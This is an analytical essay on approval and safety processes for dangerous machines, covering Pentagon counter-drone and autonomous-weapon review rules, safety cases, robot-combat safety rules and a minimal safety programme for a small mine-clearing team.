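Refusing permission has become harder for one class of weapon, those that bring down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Anyone who rejects a request to use such a weapon must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's drone defences. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the applicant must notify Hegseth's office. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record every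 delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

Hegseth also told the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the official announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That is reasonable for identical hardware, since a second board would find little that the first one missed. It is riskier for software that changes often, because an update will be reviewed only if somebody notices that it is a material change.

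Requiring a signed reason for a refusal is good practice because it shows the applicant what to fix. But the reported measures add this paperwork only to refusals, so an overworked reviewer with a doubtful case will learn that approval is easier, even though the announcement also forbids compromising anyone's safety. Requiring a signed explanation for approvals as well would be fairer.

### Who signs

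Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a risk's rating in the risk matrix determines who may accept it. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to an executive who oversees several programmes, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the people who will use the machine must also agree to any serious or high risk.

Under this arrangement, a hazard that could kill somebody counts as a medium risk if it is improbable enough, and the manager can accept a medium risk alone. The manager therefore has a reason to prefer a medium rating to a serious one, because a medium rating leaves the decision to the manager. Whoever rates the risk should not depend on the manager for a job or a promotion.

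A person with a deadline to meet is a poor judge of whether the machine is safe to run, even when honest. Suppose a manager will get a $20,000 bonus for delivering on time, and the machine has a 1 in 200 chance of killing a technician. Delay will certainly cost the manager the bonus, while the accident will probably never happen. The manager will tend to notice every reason to think the risk is lower than 1 in 200 and few reasons to think it is higher.

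The manager should present the case for running the machine and see the reasons for a refusal, because a manager could fairly object that an outsider knows the machine less well and loses nothing by refusing everything. That objection doesn't mean the manager should also make the decision.

### The senior review and its waiver

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons twice.

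| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual controls and training have shown that they can |
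| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safety measures are in place, and somebody is watching for changes that could cause a failure |
| Testing | The programme has a plan for realistic tests | The tests have assessed the weapon, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

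All three officials have to agree each time, so any one of them can block the weapon. None of them manages the programme, so they are independent of a manager's deadline, but they all work under the same defence secretary and are still subject to political deadlines.

Several kinds of weapon skip this review and go through ordinary approvals, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or occupied base by attacking only objects, such as incoming missiles. Just Security argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets for a weapon to qualify as semi-autonomous. But the directive's glossary does exclude groups as broad as a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Under that definition, a drone that an operator sends to find "any tank of this type" is autonomous and needs the senior review.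 The glossary doesn't settle what happens when an approved formation scatters.

The review also covers modifications. A unit that adds target-selecting software to an ordinary armed drone has made a new autonomous weapon, and a colonel's approval is not enough to field it. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a unit can test the modified drone on a range without the second approval. The mine-clearing vehicle is outside the directive because it isn't a weapon.

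In cases of urgent military need, the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver paragraph contains no time limit or other conditions. The weapon must still undergo realistic testing and a legal review, which are separate requirements. In an emergency, it may be right to drop the senior review and keep these, but a waiver should expire. Otherwise the weapon may still be in service without a senior review long after the emergency has ended.

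These rules may soon change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it still applies. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to deaths by friendly fire, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident in the hope that the host country would expel American forces. Congress could also write its own rules, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it was uncertain whether the Senate's draft would become law.

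### Arguing that a machine is safe

Developers of driverless vehicles often use a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer has to make claims, support them, and address long lists of things that people tend to forget, from unusual pedestrians to maintenance mistakes. The standard doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a maximum accident rate. An assessor independent of the developers then checks the argument, but the assessor can work for the same company.

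A small part of a safety case for the mine-clearing vehicle might look like this:

- **Claim:** the flail will not start while the technician is clearing debris at the quarry.
- **Argument:** the technician's lock cuts the power without involving the computer, and the software stays stopped until somebody resets it.
- **Evidence:** the lock held in 3,000 bench trials, and the software sent no start command in 50 radio interruptions.
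- **What would prove the claim wrong:** the technician ever finds the switch on after the operator has reported it off.

The last line resembles what UL 4600 calls a safety performance indicator, a measurement used to check whether a claim is still true once the machine is in use. This line is the most useful part of the document for a small team, because the team can use it to recognize when the document is no longer reliable.

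Because the standard sets no pass mark, a developer can fit the argument to a new kind of machine, but can also argue persuasively that an unsafe machine is safe. People who set out to argue that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and the independent adviser had approved the work without reading it properly.

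A small team can reduce this danger by giving one person a day to argue in writing that the machine will kill somebody within a year. If the safety case doesn't address the strongest point in that argument, the machine isn't ready to run.

### Amateurs with rules

Hobbyists who build fighting robots have handled dangerous machines for decades without a laboratory. In the largest classes a robot weighs about 110 kilograms, and many carry a spinning bar or drum. The kinetic energy of a uniform spinning bar is one-sixth of its mass times the square of its tip speed. A 25-kilogram bar with a tip speed of 100 metres a second therefore holds about 42 kilojoules, about twice the energy of a 20-kilogram drone falling from 100 metres.

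Many American robot combat events use the Standardized Procedures for the Advancement of Robotic Combat (SPARC). The robots fight inside a closed arena with strong transparent walls. Outside it, each robot's weapon must have a brightly coloured locking bar or pin that physically prevents it from moving, and blocks must hold the wheels off the ground. The builder switches on the power with the lock still in place, removes the lock and leaves. After the fight, the builder must be able to shut off all power by hand within 60 seconds, and a spinning weapon must stop within 60 seconds of losing power. Each robot must pass an inspection before it can compete, which includes checking that it stops when it loses the radio signal.

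Most of these robots are remote-controlled, but the rules also cover autonomous functions. These must be off when the robot starts, and the driver must be able to arm and disarm them by radio. They must also switch off if the signal fails. If damage prevents the driver from disarming the robot, it must disarm itself after a set time.

Nobody has to trust the robot's software or workmanship under these rules, because the arena contains the robot when it breaks, as it often does. Independent inspection also needs few people. One inspector who owns none of the robots can check 50 in a weekend and loses little by rejecting one. Several start-ups or workshops could share an inspector too. But it is hard to tell how much safer the rules make the hobby without a count of injuries per hour of handling, and an arena can't contain a machine that has to work in a field or among people.

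Machine-art groups run equally violent machines in art performances. Survival Research Laboratories, which Mark Pauline founded in San Francisco in 1978, stages shows in which large machines with flamethrowers and other destructive equipment attack props and one another. People operate most of the machines by remote control. Fire departments and host venues can refuse to permit a show, but the group spends most of its time in the workshop, which isn't covered by a common rulebook or pool of inspectors like those of robot combat.

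Pauline badly injured his right hand in 1982 while working on a rocket motor, and surgeons later used his toes to replace missing fingers. In 2007, a crew member suffered a severe head injury in Amsterdam, where the group had been performing. These accidents suggest that skill and experience are a poor substitute for a rule that bans certain energy sources from the workshop. Two accidents in almost 30 years are too few to show that art is more dangerous than sport, especially as robot combat bans explosives and this group has used them.

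### A minimum for eight people

The team with the mine-clearing vehicle can put together a basic programme in a few weeks. Each part substitutes for something a good laboratory has, but gives less protection.

| What the team does | What it replaces | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one member authority to stop work | A safety office outside the project | Much, because the founder can still dismiss that person |
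| Borrows an outside reviewer | A review board | Much, because one person knows only some of the dangers |
| Keeps a hazard list | Safety engineers' analysis | Little for familiar hazards, more for ones nobody on the team has met |
| Tests its emergency stop every morning | Certified equipment and a maintenance department | Little if it buys certified parts, much if it builds its own |
| Hires a range | A permanent guarded test area | Little on the day, but the team gets far fewer days |
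| Writes down the limits of use | Formal approval of dangerous experiments | Some, because nobody outside checks that the team obeys them |
| Keeps a near-miss log | Incident reports from a whole organisation | Much, because one team sees few incidents |

The authority to stop work should go to somebody who understands the machine and did not promise the delivery date. Anyone on the team may stop a run, but only this person may allow it to restart. If this person is ill, a named deputy takes over or the machine does not run. The team can reduce the threat of dismissal for stopping work by sending a record of each stop and its reason to the outside reviewer, who would then notice if the person lost the job soon afterward.

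The reviewer could be an engineer from a university, a mine-clearance organisation or another start-up that wants the same favour in return. Suppose a competent reviewer has an even chance of spotting a particular fatal flaw. One reviewer would miss it 50 times in 100, two working independently would both miss it 25 times, and five would all miss it about 3 times. Two reviewers for a day each are probably worth more than one for two days, particularly if one knows software and the other knows heavy machinery. The team should pay any fee before it hears the verdict, and promise in writing not to run the vehicle until it has answered each serious objection.

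Five hired days on the range at 20 runs a day give the team only 100 runs, which limits what it can claim. Testing the emergency stop each morning adds evidence with almost no extra effort. By the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, 200 working days without a failure support the claim that the stop fails less than about once in 67 tests. That still isn't good enough for a machine that can kill, so the team has to keep people away from the flail as well.

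The near-miss log needs information from outside the team for a similar reason. The team could exchange logs every month with other operators of heavy machines, leaving out anything commercially sensitive, and read public accident reports for machines like its own.

The written limits and the risk acceptance can share one page, which might read, "We will run vehicle 2 with software version 14 at the quarry from 1 to 30 June, in daylight, on slopes below 15 degrees, with nobody inside the exclusion distance while the flail turns. The main remaining danger is that mud jams the lock." The page expires on 30 June, or sooner if the software or the site changes.

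The founder, who usually carries the legal responsibility, will have to sign this page but should sign last. The technician, who works closest to the flail, and the member who can stop work should sign first, and either should be able to refuse. The technician then has a role like that of the users' representative in a defence programme. A hobbyist who works alone can ask a club's safety officer for a second signature, and a front-line workshop can ask a technician from a neighbouring unit.

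### What a small team cannot replace

Small teams most clearly lack expertise in explosives. A careful amateur can learn many skills by making mistakes, but a first mistake with explosives may be fatal. A reviewer who knows robots well but not explosives can add to the danger by approving a device he doesn't understand. A unit without a qualified explosives specialist should fly unarmed, or use only approved munitions in the way their instructions allow.

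The team also can't run a large number of tests. Even if the vehicle's person-detector passed 300 tests without a miss, that result would still be consistent with up to 60 misses over the vehicle's 6,000 debris clearings. More careful software work won't supply the missing evidence. The team should therefore arrange the job so that nobody's life depends on the detector, for example by locking off the tracks as well as the flail before the technician walks up.

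Finally, a team can't be independent of whoever pays for it. If an investor will release the next payment only when the vehicle clears a field in June, everyone's wages depend on running it then, including those of the person who can stop work. The team can ask for a contract in which a safety stop extends the deadline. A military unit has the same problem when the commander who wants the drone also controls the unit's budget and its members' careers, but the unit has no contract to renegotiate.

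When one of these gaps affects a danger that could kill somebody, the team has to change the machine or its job. It can lower the speed or fit a lighter flail to reduce the energy involved. It can also have an operator steer the vehicle from behind a barrier, which removes the need to prove that the route planner is safe. If neither change makes the remaining risk acceptable, the vehicle shouldn't run. The team will find this easier to accept if it has written down beforehand what result would make it stop.

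### Judging a team from outside

Even a rich organisation can write safeguards and mostly fail to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's own guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three were in post by February 2026.

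An insurer, a customer or a worried relative can check a small team in about two hours. The check is more useful if they ask for things that are hard to produce the night before.

| What to check | Evidence to demand | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop work | The date of the last stop, the reason, and who allowed the restart | Nobody has ever used it, or its holder is responsible for the deadline |
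| Outside review | The reviewer's own notes, and what the team changed as a result | The reviewer never saw the machine, or changed nothing |
| Hazard list | The technician's answer to "which job here frightens you most?" | That job isn't on the list |
| Emergency stop | A demonstration on the spot, first with the button and then by switching off the transmitter | The only person who knows how to do it is away |
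| Test record | Every run with the current software, including failures | The total mixes several versions, or contains no failures at all |
| Limits of use | The operator's account, from memory, of when work must stop | The machine's logs show it working outside the limits |
| Near-miss log | The last five entries and the reply to each | It is empty, or somebody wrote all the entries on one day |
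| Explosives, if any | The name of a qualified specialist, and a phone call to that person | The specialist has never heard of this machine |
| Risk acceptance | A signed page with a place, a software version and an expiry date | The signature is later than the first run, or belongs only to the person who promised delivery |
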